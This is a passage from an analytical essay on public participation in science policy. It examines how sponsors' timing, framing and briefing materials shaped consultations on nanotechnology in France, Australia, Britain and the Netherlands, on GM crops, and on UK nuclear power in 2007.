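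The main objection to upstream engagement is that an early discussion can reach people before the opponents do. The academies had recommended holding the debate before "deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear". People probably think more freely before opposing camps form, but critics have also had no time to organise by then, so the advice suits both a sponsor who wants to learn and one who wants to avoid opposition. An exercise's timing is therefore weak evidence of its purpose. Better evidence is whether participants may question the research itself, and whether anyone with a budget has to answer them.

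The debate was also "upstream" only in the sense that it came early in the development of nanotechnology products. Britain had supported nanotechnology research since the mid-1980s, and by the mid-2000s the United States was spending about a billion dollars a year on it.

### Grenoble builds first

Grenoble, a city in the French Alps, has a long history of military and nuclear research. Between 2002 and 2005 the city, the regional administration and the Atomic Energy Commission, a state research body, put €193 million into building Minatec, a large nanotechnology complex there. According to *From Nano Backlash to Public Indifference* (Bensaude-Vincent, 2021), they held no public debate before the major decisions. Bensaude-Vincent was not a neutral observer of what followed, because from 2007 she was president of VivAgora, an association that organised its own debates on new technologies,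 mostly under contract to public agencies.

A small group of local activists called Pièces et Main d'Œuvre ("parts and labour") had been attacking nanotechnology since 2003. They objected less to the possible toxicity of nanoparticles than to the small circle of people who had decided what Grenoble's laboratories and industries should be for. In 2005 the metropolitan authority asked a group of social scientists led by Pierre-Benoît Joly how to organise a discussion with residents. The group recommended a citizen conference on how the area managed new technologies. *Asking the relevant questions about public participation* (Laurent, 2009) reports that no such conference took place. VivAgora held public meetings instead, and local officials did not seriously engage with them. The officials saw research policy as a technical and economic matter, and believed citizens had a duty to get informed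 and trust the people in charge.

The activists were just as hostile to the social scientists. They called Joly a "mercenary" who sold tricks for making technology acceptable, and they broke up a local debate. In June 2006 they demonstrated at Minatec's opening ceremony. VivAgora's six debates in Grenoble still went ahead fairly peacefully. By December the participants had identified four concerns: toxicity, responsibility in case of disaster, privacy, and what and whom nanotechnology was for, a question that the investment in Minatec had already largely settled.

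### The French national debate

In 2009 seven ministries asked the National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP), a state agency with independent status, to organise a national debate. The first public meeting took place in October 2009, after the government had already committed to developing nanotechnology. In December 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy had announced a national nanotechnology strategy with centres at Saclay, Grenoble and Toulouse, and in May 2009 two ministers had asked the Atomic Energy Commission to treat nanotechnology as a priority from 2010 to 2013.

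The activists announced that they would boycott the debate. Jean Bergougnoux, who chaired it and had previously run the state electricity company and the national railway, wrote to them in July asking them to reconsider. They printed his letter with their replies in Pièces et Main d'Œuvre's *Aujourd'hui le nanomonde* (2009). Bergougnoux conceded that the authorities had triggered the debate but claimed "total independence" from the state and from everyone with an interest in nanotechnology. He said his commission would hide nothing about the risks, listen to every position, and report objectively what people had said, but would not arbitrate or make recommendations.

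Pièces et Main d'Œuvre answered that whoever funds a debate controls it. The president, the prime minister and the heads of the two chambers of parliament appointed many of the CNDP's members, and the environment ministry housed and funded it. The ministry had also hired a public relations agency, I&E Consultants, to run the meetings. The activists also pointed out that the seven ministries had written the dossier on which the debate was based.

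Some of these facts are stronger evidence than others. Most independent public bodies get their members and money from the state, so that alone doesn't show that anyone gave Bergougnoux orders. The contract with the agency, as the activists reprinted it, covers running meetings, attracting participants, printing materials and dealing with the press, which any event of this size needs. A trade website reported that the agency would also carry out "online opinion management", an alarming phrase that does not come from the contract.

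The dossier is better evidence. According to the CNDP, the ministries remained "totally responsible" for its content. In their summary, they described the aim of the debate as spreading factual information so that as many people as possible could follow a fast-growing field, which is the deficit model almost word for word. In their letter to the CNDP, they asked how the state should support nanotechnology research, not whether it should, though the activists quoted only the first item of a longer list. According to Pièces et Main d'Œuvre's *Débat bidon dans un bunker*, the environment minister, Jean-Louis Borloo, said in a film that opened the meetings that the question was not whether to be for or against.

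The activists' slogan was "Participer, c'est accepter" ("to participate is to accept"). They argued that if they came, the organisers could say that the opponents had approved the process. They also argued that talking with promoters draws critics into a search for common ground, which ends in small concessions. Their example was the labelling of GM food. Campaigners had celebrated it as a victory, but the activists thought the industry had been waiting for that concession so that it could start selling.

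They traced the idea to sociologists at France Télécom, whose motto was supposedly that getting people to take part gets them to accept, but they gave no source. The slogan does not hold as a general rule, since thousands of people took part in GM Nation? and remained hostile. It is more plausible as a warning to organised opponents, because a sponsor gains something from their presence whatever they say.

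### From open meetings to a locked basement

The commission planned seventeen public meetings between October 2009 and February 2010. Bergougnoux had hoped for 10,000 to 12,000 participants. The activists, citing the commission's minutes, said the first seven meetings drew an average of 200 to 300 people, less than half of what he needed to reach that total. They blamed the organisers for inviting laboratories and associations and doing little to reach anyone else, and said nobody they had asked in eight cities had known about the debate.

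The activists had called for "sabotage" as well as a boycott. After one or two calm evenings, they disrupted meeting after meeting with noise and theatrical gestures, and the organisers had to cancel debates in five cities. In Besançon, guards checked people three times at the door, and staff asked them to sign a promise not to disturb the discussion. Bensaude-Vincent estimates that no more than 3,000 to 4,000 people took part in all, and 263 comments came in online. If the debate cost €2 million, as the activists claimed, it cost at least €500 per participant.

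By February the organisers were holding closed sessions. Laurent (2017), in *Democratic Experiments*, describes attending one on ethics and governance. He registered online with his mobile number and went to a Paris metro station, where a woman handed him a map. Behind an unmarked door, two guards checked his identity and sent him down to a basement. His discussion group included the CNDP's president, an agriculture ministry official, an environmentalist who worked with industry and a member of a consumer organisation. A television crew filmed them to show that the debate was taking place. The consumer representative wanted shoppers to know which foods contained nanomaterials, and the ministry official replied that no food contained them.

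The disruptions make it harder to judge the debate. If the meetings had run as planned and produced a strong demand to stop or redirect the research, the government's answer would have shown how open it was. The activists prevented that test and gave the organisers a reason to shut out the public. But the commitments of 2008 and 2009 are documented, and they support the charge that the debate could not change the direction of research. The charge that the debate was staged is harder to prove. The ministries' dossier and Borloo's film show that the sponsors did not want to discuss rejection, but no published memo or brief shows that they set up the debate to obtain consent.

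The debate was less obviously futile on regulation. In 2011 France became the first country to require companies to declare substances in nanoparticle form. One would expect such a rule to still be open to debate after the investment had been made, although its date alone does not show that the debate led to it. The government's direct response was limited. According to Bensaude-Vincent, it took two years to announce a permanent website for dialogue and another for information, and it carried out neither plan.

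The experience also affected public debate on the next technology, synthetic biology, which is the design of organisms with new functions. In 2013 a new observatory planned nine short public dialogues on the subject. Activists disrupted the first, on 25 April, and the organisers cancelled the rest. Bensaude-Vincent thinks the disruption gave them an excuse to cancel, because the government feared that the public would obstruct the field.

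VivAgora's later work shows how readily discussion of a developed technology turns to risk. The group had criticised the CNDP for reducing the public's concerns to a balance of risks and benefits. By 2012 it was working with the cosmetics company L'Oréal on whether a new sunscreen should contain titanium dioxide nanoparticles, a project that several civil society groups refused to join. The toxicity of everyday products turned out to be the one subject that companies and consumers could easily discuss with each other. Bensaude-Vincent calls this an ironic vindication of the approach VivAgora had criticised.

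### Australia: three charges and a reply

The Australian dispute was quieter, and both sides published in the same academic journal. The researchers Kristen Lyons and James Whelan examined several exercises run by the federal and state governments. They argued that industry interests had captured policymakers and regulators, that the organisers had excluded dissenting voices, and that the exercises had no connection with policymaking. Craig Cormick, who worked on public engagement at the Australian Office of Nanotechnology, part of the federal industry department, replied to these charges and to a related complaint that the public was involved only downstream.

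On industry influence, Cormick said that a government is close to industry but also to the community that elects it. From 2007 to 2008 his office's main activity had been a national series of public forums designed to be free of industry input, with speakers from groups such as Friends of the Earth. He accused his critics of relying too heavily on one workshop, held in 2008 to discuss how to engage the public, and he gave its attendance:

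| Group | Number attending |
|---|---|
| Government | 15 |
| Researchers | 9 |
| Consumer representatives | 8 |
| Non-governmental organisations and "change agents" | 8 |
| Industry | 5 |

The figures show that industry representatives did not dominate attendance. But the charge of capture was about whose interests the officials served, and officials were by far the largest group, so the figures do not refute it. Cormick objected that government agencies disagree too much to count as a bloc, which is often true. Lyons and Whelan did not prove capture either. Part of their evidence was that officials at these events routinely made optimistic statements about nanotechnology, which officials can do without having been captured.

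The charge of exclusion fails for the workshop, because Friends of the Earth was invited and declined. Cormick (2009) reports in *Piecing Together the Elephant* that it declined partly because it thought the list of participants leaned too far towards industry, which turned out to be the smallest group there. However, a market research company had picked the five members of the general public who came, choosing them for their middling attitudes to nanotechnology. That suited an office that wanted to hear from people other than activists, but it also meant that no ordinary citizen with strong doubts would be present unless an organisation sent one.

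Critics had a better case in Queensland, where the state government ran a dialogue in August 2008. According to a Friends of the Earth statement in Nanowerk's *Australia's first nanotechnology dialogue criticized as industry-biased* (2008), 12 members of the public met eight nanotechnology scientists, some employed by industry groups, and one social scientist. Nobody came from the environmental, health or civil liberties groups or the unions that had criticised nanotechnology policy. The statement is an opponent's account, but its claims are specific and easy to check. Cormick's reply did not address this panel's make-up.

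On the complaint about timing, he pointed out that scientists had discussed early-stage research with the public at the forums, at Rotary clubs and in pubs, and had valued what they heard. These conversations did take place upstream, but a scientist who hears an objection at a Rotary club is free to ignore it, and the people who allocate the research budget may never hear it.

Cormick's answer on policy was his weakest. Lyons and Whelan had mocked a government survey in which only 8% of respondents, or 88 people, said they knew what nanotechnology was and how it worked, calling it a poor foundation for policy. He reasonably replied that such surveys exist to track attitudes over time, but he named no policy that any of the exercises had changed. He conceded that many engagement activities have trouble turning their results into policy, and that some agencies do not know what to do with the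 results.

Cormick's own office had set a higher standard. The report of its workshop, as Nanowerk (2009) summarised it, proposed that public engagement be "consequential", meaning that it should materially affect how the country governs new technologies. The workshop itself had no such effect. Cormick wrote that most participants defended their positions more strongly than before, and the practical results he listed were some new partnerships and more engagement activities.

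### NanoJury UK

Doug Parr of Greenpeace and Mark Welland of Cambridge started the 2005 NanoJury, Britain's best-known attempt at upstream engagement. Greenpeace, the Cambridge researchers, a European research network and a Newcastle University centre specialising in public participation shared the cash cost of £45,000, and *The Guardian* joined as media partner. Parr explains in *NanoJury UK* that he wanted citizens to have influence before political and economic commitments to damaging uses of a technology grew strong.

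The jurors came from Calderdale, in West Yorkshire. Gavelin and colleagues, one of whom had coordinated Cambridge's part in the project, count 16 jurors, while Singh, who worked on the jury, counts 25. The jurors spent the first eight evenings on young people and crime, a subject they had chosen themselves, and the next ten on nanotechnology. Singh noticed that the organisers helped the jurors find the witnesses they wanted for the first subject but chose the witnesses for nanotechnology themselves, which he thought left the jurors in a rather passive role.

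The sponsors' differences made the work hard. In Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK*, the physicist Richard Jones calls it one of the most stressful things he had done in his career and says he wrote a resignation letter but never sent it. He admired the lead facilitator, Tom Wakeford, but says Wakeford's strong political views made things difficult for the scientists. According to Jones, Wakeford admitted that he did not always keep those views out of the process.

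Four jurors presented the results in London on 21 September 2005. The jury wanted the National Health Service to offer new nanomedicines to everyone, and wanted public money to go to technologies that would bring jobs or help with long-term problems such as health and the environment. It asked for safety tests and plain-English labels for manufactured nanoparticles, and for more openness about where research money went. It also told scientists to use fewer long words. Asked for their general view, all four said they were very positive about nanotechnology as long as it was safe. Unlike the closed groups in GM Nation?, they said that learning more had not made them more negative.

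This verdict is some of the better evidence that a panel can approve of a technology without anyone engineering its consent. The jurors heard the case for a moratorium from Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had called for one in 2002. Greenpeace was a sponsor, and according to Jones, if the facilitator leaned at all, it was not towards the scientists. The jury still did not ask for a moratorium. However, the jury was small and its approval was conditional.

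Almost everyone with a stake in nanotechnology was pleased. The chief operating officer of Oxonica, a nanomaterials company, welcomed the balanced tone. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, who evaluated the jury, called it a successful first step and concluded that science and business need not fear public engagement. This praise is revealing because it recommends the method to sponsors as unlikely to hurt them. Parr was disappointed. He later wrote that the recommendations looked "relatively anodyne and inconsistent" at first sight, but thought they raised basic questions about who benefits from research and who decides.

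According to the *Report on the Presentation of the Provisional Recommendations of NanoJury UK* (2005), working groups at the launch found that no part of government considered the jury's broader concerns its responsibility. The government's representative suggested raising them through the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, but that group existed to record what organisers learned from public engagement and had no power over policy. Adrian Butt, who chaired the committee that coordinated nanotechnology policy between departments, promised to put the jury's recommendations to the committee and report back, but said that such exercises provide "social intelligence" and do not determine policy by themselves.

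The research budget was just as hard to establish. Parr observed that neither the jurors nor anyone on the expert panel overseeing them could say how much Britain was spending on nanotechnology, on what and for what purpose. Moving the discussion upstream avoided the problem of Grenoble, since the jury in 2005 had no Minatec to reject, but it also left the jury with no particular decision to influence. One juror remarked that some of the work was so far ahead that even the scientists did not know where it was going.

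### Participation as economic policy

In *Producing the post-Fordist public*, Gregory and Thorpe (2010) argue that public participation became prominent in British science policy, despite deciding little, mainly because it suited the government's economic strategy. A "post-Fordist" economy depends less on mass production than on knowledge, services and rapid innovation, so it needs customers who are curious about new products and comfortable with change. In their view, participants do unpaid work by talking through their hopes and worries, which shows developers what will sell and gets the participants used to the technology. The exercises, they write, "prepare the product for the market and the market for the product".

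Thorpe (2010), in *Participation as Post-Fordist Politics*, traces the idea of public participation from the magazine *Marxism Today* in the 1980s through Demos to Tony Blair's government, where Geoff Mulgan, a founder of Demos, became head of policy in the prime minister's office. He quotes Sciencewise, the state programme that funded public dialogue on science, which in 2008 gave its objective as building confidence in decisions about science and building on the public's "generally positive views". He also quotes a government consultation paper from the same year, which said that everyone should be "a confident consumer of science and technology". Thorpe argues that if ministers believe Britain must innovate or fall behind, they have already settled the course and left the public little to deliberate about.

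The nanotechnology projects offer some support. Demos ran four public dialogues with a Sciencewise grant, one of them with the consumer goods company Unilever. Focus groups in Newcastle and London discussed possible uses of nanotechnology in hair products, oral care and food. These discussions come very close to market research. The projects also fit Stilgoe and colleagues' observation that money for dialogue follows the technologies that governments consider strategically important.

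But that pattern also has an innocent explanation, since taxpayers most deserve a say on technologies that receive a lot of public money. And Thorpe's evidence consists largely of policy papers, whose writers had to justify public dialogue to a department responsible for trade and industry. They would probably have written about competitiveness whatever their other motives.

The theory also risks explaining every outcome, since a panel's approval can be taken as proof that the organisers have prepared the market, and its objections as proof that they have learned what the market will not accept. To be testable, the theory must be one that some evidence could count against. Such evidence would include the state regularly paying for dialogues on matters with no commercial promise, letting panels recommend stopping a profitable line of research and then acting on the advice, or continuing to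 fund open debates that had already hurt an industry.

The record on those tests is mixed. GM Nation? embarrassed a government that favoured biotechnology, and ministers funded more dialogue afterwards, though they moved it to an earlier stage and mostly to smaller groups. The NanoJury does not fit the theory well, because a campaign group that distrusted commercial science helped to start and fund it. In France, the national debate turned nanotechnology into a bitter quarrel, which counts against any claim that participation reliably helps to sell a technology. That failure does not show that the government wanted anything other than to sell nanotechnology, and its reluctance to hold a similar debate on synthetic biology suggests that it lost interest in participation once participation became a risk. Nanotechnology spread into French medicines, cosmetics and electronics anyway. Bensaude-Vincent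 writes that by the 2010s the public had become indifferent to it, and even the Grenoble activists had largely moved on.

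## How the sponsor's question limits the answer

A sponsor can hold a debate early, fund it properly and let everyone speak, and still settle much of the result by choosing the question. Framing means choosing the question and which answers are admissible. Because nobody stops them from talking, participants may not notice the framing until the end, when their conclusion does not fit anywhere in the report.

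### One panel, two questions

In an invented case, a farm ministry is deciding whether to let growers plant a beet engineered to survive a weedkiller, and it recruits a panel of 20. The panel also hears about camera-guided mechanical hoes. After three weekends, 12 members think the hoes are the better way to control weeds, but could accept the beet if growers labelled it and left wide gaps between fields. Five prefer the beet and accept the same conditions. The other three think growers manage well enough already and would refuse the beet on any terms.

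The ministry could put either of two questions to them, and each permits its own set of verdicts:

| "Under what conditions should growers be allowed to plant this beet?" | "Do growers need a new way to control weeds, and what could provide it?" |
|---|---|
| Allow it as it is | Yes, and the beet is the best way |
| Allow it with labels, gaps or monitoring | Yes, but another method is better |
| Allow it only after more tests | Yes, but try several methods before choosing |
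| Refuse it, because no conditions would be enough | No, present methods are good enough |

When the panel is asked about conditions, it votes 17 to 3 to allow the beet with labels and gaps, and the ministry can truthfully announce that citizens support it with conditions. When the panel is asked about need, 12 members choose the hoes, five the beet and three nothing new, so the beet loses. Nobody has lied, changed their mind or heard different evidence between the two votes, but the question about conditions gave the 12 members who preferred the hoes no way to say so.

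The question about need is also slanted. Answering it would not help a licensing official decide how wide the gaps should be. Most products can be sold without proof that the country needs them, so requiring that proof makes GM crops harder to justify. A campaigner against GM crops would therefore choose this question, and the ministry might avoid it.

Regulators could ask more than these two questions. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, lists a series that begins with "Do we need this?" and continues with what would be best, safest, safe enough and tolerable. The least demanding question is whether a product is no worse than the worst current practice, which he says is what regulators routinely ask.

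### Why officials ask about safety

Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, offers an explanation of why institutions so often ask about risks and so rarely about purposes. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University who would resign in 2010 from the group overseeing the planned dialogue on GM food, argues in five steps:

1. Officials and their scientific advisers treat a dispute about a technology as a scientific question: is it safe?
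2. They also decide which dangers count. In the nuclear disputes of the 1970s, they took "risk" to mean deaths from a power station's routine radiation. This left out waste, uranium mining, nuclear weapons, civil liberties and how many more stations would follow.
3. If science settles the matter, anyone who still objects must lack something. Wynne counts five versions of this deficit model. In them the public lacks knowledge of the science, trust in scientists, an understanding that science cannot give certainty, an understanding that scientists are not responsible for how others use their work, or knowledge of the benefits.
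4. A dialogue that starts from this diagnosis asks people about consequences. The British government's ten-year science strategy of 2004 promised forums on the "ethical, health, safety and environmental impacts" of new technologies. It did not offer to discuss what the research was for.
5. The institutions therefore never examine their own purposes and conduct, which may be part of the reason people mistrust them.

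The argument depends on the factual claim that many people's concerns lie outside the official question. Wynne cites fieldwork in which researchers asked open questions instead of offering a list of answers. People worried most about effects that nobody had predicted, and took it for granted that scientists could not foresee everything. They wanted officials to admit the limits of their knowledge, plan for surprises and answer for the interests and aims behind the research, but did not usually want it to stop. These findings are consistent with GM Nation?'s framing workshops, where people talked more about who controlled the technology than about the science.

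Wynne's claim about the cause of mistrust is harder to establish. A ministry might open its purposes to discussion and find that people distrusted it as much as before, and he reports no case in which anyone tried. He also declines to say what the reformed institutions would look like. He attributes the pattern to habits that people inside institutions cannot see, rather than to deliberate deception. If he is right, a question can bias a result without anyone intending it to.

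### What assessments of GM crops left out

Levidow, a researcher at the Open University, looked for this pattern in participatory assessments that state bodies sponsored in Denmark, Germany, France and Britain between 1987 and 2003. *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (Levidow, 2007) adds a 1994 British conference and describes the method. He chose prominent, well-documented cases and compared the organisers' accounts with those of critics and participants. He attended only parts of the two British events.

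He found that the exercises helped make governments answer for how they regulated GM crops, but not for the decision to promote them. Some participants asked who would control the food supply, or whether farming needed a different kind of innovation. The exercises mostly turned these questions into proposals for safety rules and labels.

The German assessment of 1991 and 1992 shows this most clearly. About 50 people took part, including supporters and opponents of herbicide-resistant crops, regulators, and farming and consumer groups. The organisers, at a Berlin social science centre, asked them to weigh the arguments for and against the crops. Environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused. Wolfgang van den Daele, who coordinated the assessment, said it started from a technology rather than a problem.

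That starting point gave the two sides unequal tasks. Critics had to prove that the crops carried particular risks, because the state could not ban them without such proof. Supporters were meant to show benefits, but failing to do so had no consequences. The environmental groups withdrew before the assessment ended. One of their experts complained about the long reports they had to comment on, saying he had not imagined that "you could destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people".

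Van den Daele replied that anyone who joins a scientific assessment must accept the judgment of science on matters of fact. Years later he said that the groups' arguments about risk had stood in for political arguments about democracy and how society should develop. Bernhard Gill, a social scientist who attended, told Levidow that some of the groups had thought they were joining something like a parliament, and that van den Daele portrayed it as a court of science only afterwards. Van den Daele was probably right that the quarrel was political. But the groups had openly asked for a comparison with other methods, which evidence can inform, and he had turned them down.

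Levidow saw a similar imbalance in February 2003 at a Royal Society meeting, part of the government's review of GM science. Speakers freely said that the world needed GM crops to feed people and protect the environment. When others questioned this, the chairman cut them off for going beyond science.

Denmark is a partial exception. Under pressure from Parliament and environmental groups, its regulators had to consider how GM crops would affect herbicide use and farming as a whole. Danish officials proposed the same approach for the European Union, which accepted it in the late 1990s. A wider question therefore changed how governments judged the crops. But when a Danish panel asked in 1999 for measures to stop a few companies from monopolising GM products, the response was again mainly stricter control of biological risks.

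Levidow relies heavily on critics' accounts, and he had no similar panels with different questions to compare. The German case comes closest to proof of bias, because the participants themselves identified the missing option and some left because of its absence.

### Opening up and closing down

Stirling thinks that replacing the experts with citizens would not by itself solve this problem. In his terms, an assessment closes down a decision when it ends in a single recommendation that seems to follow from the evidence. It opens the decision up when it sets out several defensible courses of action and shows which assumptions and values lead to each. In *Opening up or closing down?* (2005), he calls this distinction "equally relevant to participatory and analytic approaches".

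Expert committees close down a decision when they reduce patchy evidence to a single risk figure. They can open it up by giving a range and explaining the assumptions behind each end. Citizen panels close down a decision when a moderator presses them to agree, and can open it up by publishing their disagreements.

At the British conference of 1994, citizens narrowed their own concerns when they wrote their report. London's Science Museum organised the conference, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), a public research funder, paid for it. The council hesitated at first, then agreed partly because GM crops seemed "the least contentious" area of biotechnology. Panel members discussed among themselves who controlled the research. The organisers told them to write one report with no minority views, and in that report their concerns narrowed largely to safety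 controls and patents. The organisers announced that the panel had given the field its "qualified support". A campaign group published excerpts from the same report under the title "Whose consensus?"

Stirling's deeper reason for distrusting single verdicts is that people disagree about what counts as harm. One person worries about wildlife, another about small farmers and a third about who controls seeds, and they would still disagree even if they knew exactly what the crop would do. He appeals to a branch of economics that began with Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem is a reason not to treat one panel's verdict as the answer that any fair procedure would have reached. It concerns only ways of combining preferences, so it does not show that discussion can never bring people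 to agree.

*Experiments in Technology Assessment for International Development* distinguishes "broadening out" the inputs to an assessment from "opening up" its outputs. An assessment can do the first without the second, as when a panel hears from farmers, priests and ecologists but still has to produce one paragraph that everyone will sign.

Opening up makes it harder to hold a sponsor to account. A minister who receives four well-argued options can pick the one she already wanted, whereas ignoring a single unwelcome recommendation would embarrass her. Stirling replies that she must then defend the choice as her own and cannot attribute it to science or the public. This helps only if someone asks her to justify the choice.

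### The Dutch nanotechnology dialogue

In 2009 the Dutch government tried to avoid a loaded question by handing a national dialogue on nanotechnology to an independent committee of nine. Critics had accused the government of framing an earlier debate on biotechnology and food in favour of GM products. The committee's chairman said that nobody should hold the steering wheel "except society itself". Its job was to find ethical and social issues that no existing institution was dealing with.

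In *A democratic inquiry launched and lost*, Krabbenborg describes how the committee still restricted the dialogue. She interviewed policymakers, watched four of the committee's meetings and led one of the projects it funded, so she knew the process well but was not a detached observer.

The committee invited proposals, received about 120 and funded 35. It treated citizens mainly as lay people who needed to learn about nanotechnology. It expected companies, research institutes and government agencies to use the results, not to join the discussion as partners. As a result, people had less chance to question decision-makers.

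The committee also decided what kind of participation was acceptable. An environmental group wanted to draw attention to nanoparticles in cosmetics by having naked women carry the products outside parliament. The committee refused, and one member said it preferred "reasoned discussions over heated debates". In the first round it funded no proposals from civil society groups, mainly because the proposals did not give a balanced view of the pros and cons. It then coached the groups on how to write acceptable ones. With 35 projects to fund, the committee could have balanced critical projects with favourable ones. Instead it required balance within each project, which made it hard for groups to take part as critics.

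The last restriction was the reporting form that project leaders filled in every two months. Of its seven questions, three were about management, three were about how many people and journalists the projects had reached, and only one was about findings. Several projects raised ethical questions, such as which of the values behind the development of nanotechnology were acceptable. Almost none of these appeared in the committee's final report, which stated that public knowledge had risen by ten percent and that people saw both opportunities and risks. Because the government had decided in advance to rely only on the committee's reports, almost none of the issues it had asked for reached it.

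Krabbenborg accepts that decision makers need some simplification, and she credits the committee with a pioneering attempt. She blames habit more than intent, since tools for measuring a publicity campaign were readily available and tools for recording an ethical argument were not. The sponsor's distance did not prevent this, because an independent committee can narrow a question as thoroughly as a ministry can.

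### Fear of the public's fear

*The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat* (Marris, 2015) describes a fear that would push sponsors towards narrow questions. Claire Marris, a social scientist at King's College London, spent five years among the scientists and officials promoting synthetic biology. She found that they feared the public would be afraid of it, and called this "synbiophobia-phobia". A British research council's 2009 analysis named public perceptions and fears as the main threat to the field, and people routinely cited GM crops as the disaster to avoid.

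The BBSRC and a second research council commissioned a public dialogue on synthetic biology in 2010. It brought together 129 people for a total of 14 hours of discussion. The contractor's report drew five central questions from what they said: what the research was for, why scientists wanted to do it, what they stood to gain, what else might come of it, and how they could be sure they were right.

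The press release said that most people supported the research, with conditions on how and why scientists did it. According to Marris, institutions took the conditions to mean tighter regulation and more scientists explaining their good intentions. She argues that they missed the complaint that outsiders could not see who set the research agenda or hold those people to account. Her reading is persuasive, though the words "and why" show that the press office had not entirely dropped the question of purpose.

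Marris also saw how hard the official view was to shift. She and a colleague joined the group writing a national plan for synthetic biology, and the group asked them for a chapter called "Acceptability". They persuaded it to call the chapter "Responsible Research and Innovation" and wrote that managing risks would not by itself win people over. But the published version had a prominent new subheading, "Public acceptability". Much of her other evidence is conversations she witnessed, which nobody else can check, but the council's analysis and the plan are public.

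### What a sponsor can answer for

Sponsors have good reasons to limit the question. Twenty people cannot discuss the future of farming in three weekends, and a question with no limits produces advice that nobody can use. A sponsor also misleads participants if it asks for their views on matters it cannot change.

Smith, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Knowing when to talk?*, put this reply into practice. The BBSRC was under pressure to hold a public debate on plant gene editing, and two of the four researchers worked for the body that includes it. They started by asking which of the council's decisions a debate could change. They also checked the council's own assumptions. Of the nine plant gene-editing projects it had funded, those on food security or sustainable farming all rested on the assumption that the solution was a plant with new traits. A search for people and organisations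 with relevant knowledge found 158, compared with the 44 the council already knew of.

The council had no decision on gene editing that a debate could easily inform, because it was not about to revise its overall strategy and staff did not want to favour one technique over others. The researchers advised it not to hold a debate without a link to a decision, and by 2021 it had not held one. This was more honest than holding a debate for show, but it left the public with no say, and a sponsor could use the same reasoning to avoid every awkward question. If each body answers only for its own part, as British departments did after the NanoJury, there may be no body that has to justify the overall purpose.

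Smith and colleagues also report that British research councils had held more than 16 substantial public exercises, usually about a single technology, with very stable results: conditional support for the science, trust in scientists and doubts about industry. A panel that meets to discuss one technology, with no alternatives to consider, can do little except propose conditions. The agreement between exercises is therefore weaker evidence of support than it looks, although public opinion may really be that steady.

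A limit on the question is necessary if the sponsor could not act on the answers the limit excludes. It is protective if the sponsor could act on them but would prefer not to hear them. The same limit can be necessary for one body and protective for another. A German licensing authority could not ban a crop for being unneeded, so it had reason to ask only about risk. But the research ministry that paid for the assessment could have funded other ways of controlling weeds. Likewise, a research council cannot forbid a product, but it chooses which research to fund, so it is well placed to answer "What is the purpose?"

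Another sign is whether the limit applies to both sides. "Science only" is a fair rule for a meeting if the chairman also stops people who say that the crop will feed the world. The rule protects the sponsor if the chairman allows such promises as science but excludes doubts about them.

A sponsor that has to limit its question can also say who will deal with the excluded question, and when. Even if nobody will, the sponsor can let participants record their answers to it, which takes almost no extra work. In the beet case, the ministry could keep its question about conditions and add one sentence to the result, saying that 17 of the 20 members would allow the crop but 12 of those 17 would rather have the hoes.

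## Who writes the briefing and who oversees it: nuclear power and GM food

Even a fair question can get a slanted answer if the sponsor controls what participants read beforehand. Most citizen panel members start out knowing little about the subject and have a day or a few weekends to learn it, so they rely heavily on their briefing materials. The sponsor usually hires a contractor to write these, and may appoint a steering board or invite interested groups to check them. After a British consultation on nuclear power in 2007, a professional body worked out who had changed the briefing and who had approved the changes. In a dialogue on GM food planned for 2010, two of the overseers resigned before any member of the public had taken part.

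### The promise of the "fullest" consultation

In a 2003 white paper, the British government declined to support new nuclear power stations. It promised the "fullest" possible public consultation and another white paper before any decision to build them, according to World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'* (2007). It announced a new review in November 2005, consulted the public for 12 weeks in early 2006, and concluded that July that nuclear power had a role to play.

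Greenpeace took the government to court for breaking its promise, and on 15 February 2007 Mr Justice Sullivan ruled in its favour. Judges give ministers wide freedom in how they consult, but he found that something had gone "clearly and radically wrong". Thornton and Edwards, in *Power hungry*, explain his reasons, most of which concerned what the government had told people:

- The consultation document looked like an "issues paper" and made no proposal, so its purpose was unclear.
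- It had nothing of substance on economics or nuclear waste, the two critical issues. Almost all the useful information came out after the consultation had closed.
- The little it did contain about waste was misleading.

The misleading passage concerned the government's own committee on radioactive waste. The committee published its draft report two weeks after the consultation ended, according to *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007) by Monckton Chambers, the chambers of one of Greenpeace's barristers. Sullivan held that people should have had a chance to respond to the draft.

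Greenpeace had asked the judge to quash the decision, but he only declared it unlawful, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. Ministers chose to consult again rather than appeal. Alistair Darling, the trade and industry secretary, promised to consult "properly" but wanted decisions before the end of the year, according to The Independent's *PM's nuclear power consultation was a sham, court rules*. SPRU, a science policy research centre at the University of Sussex, quotes Tony Blair, the prime minister, as saying that the ruling "won't affect policy at all". His remark supports the charge that the consultation was futile, although he left office four months later and his successor's ministers took the decision.

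The new consultation opened in May 2007. According to Participedia, it covered only nuclear power's place in an energy policy that the government had already set out. This time the document included a proposal, the government's "preliminary view" that energy companies should have the option of building new nuclear stations. People now knew what ministers wanted, which corrected one of the faults Sullivan had found. But a ministry with a declared preference was now paying for the information that people would use to judge that preference.

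### From the contractor's desk to the participants' tables

On 8 September 2007, 949 people met in nine cities to discuss the proposal. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, WWF and the Green Alliance had just withdrawn from the consultation. According to openDemocracy, they complained that it did not give fair or balanced information or properly consider the alternatives. By the end of the day, 44% of participants supported the option of new nuclear stations, according to World Nuclear News' *UK public has its say on nuclear energy* (2007).

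A research company called Opinion Leader recruited the participants, ran the events and had overall responsibility for the handouts, reference sheets and slides. Its client was the Department of Trade and Industry, which changed its name during the project. The Central Office of Information, the main contractor for GM Nation?, managed the contract. The Market Research Standards Board, which enforces the code of conduct of the Market Research Society, later traced how the written materials developed:

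1. Opinion Leader produced drafts, which officials from the ministry and the Central Office of Information reviewed at various stages.
2. A Citizens Advisory Board, which met three times, tried out the drafts, as did 30 members of the public at a rehearsal. They mainly judged whether the materials were easy to understand and use, though the advisory board also had to watch for bias.
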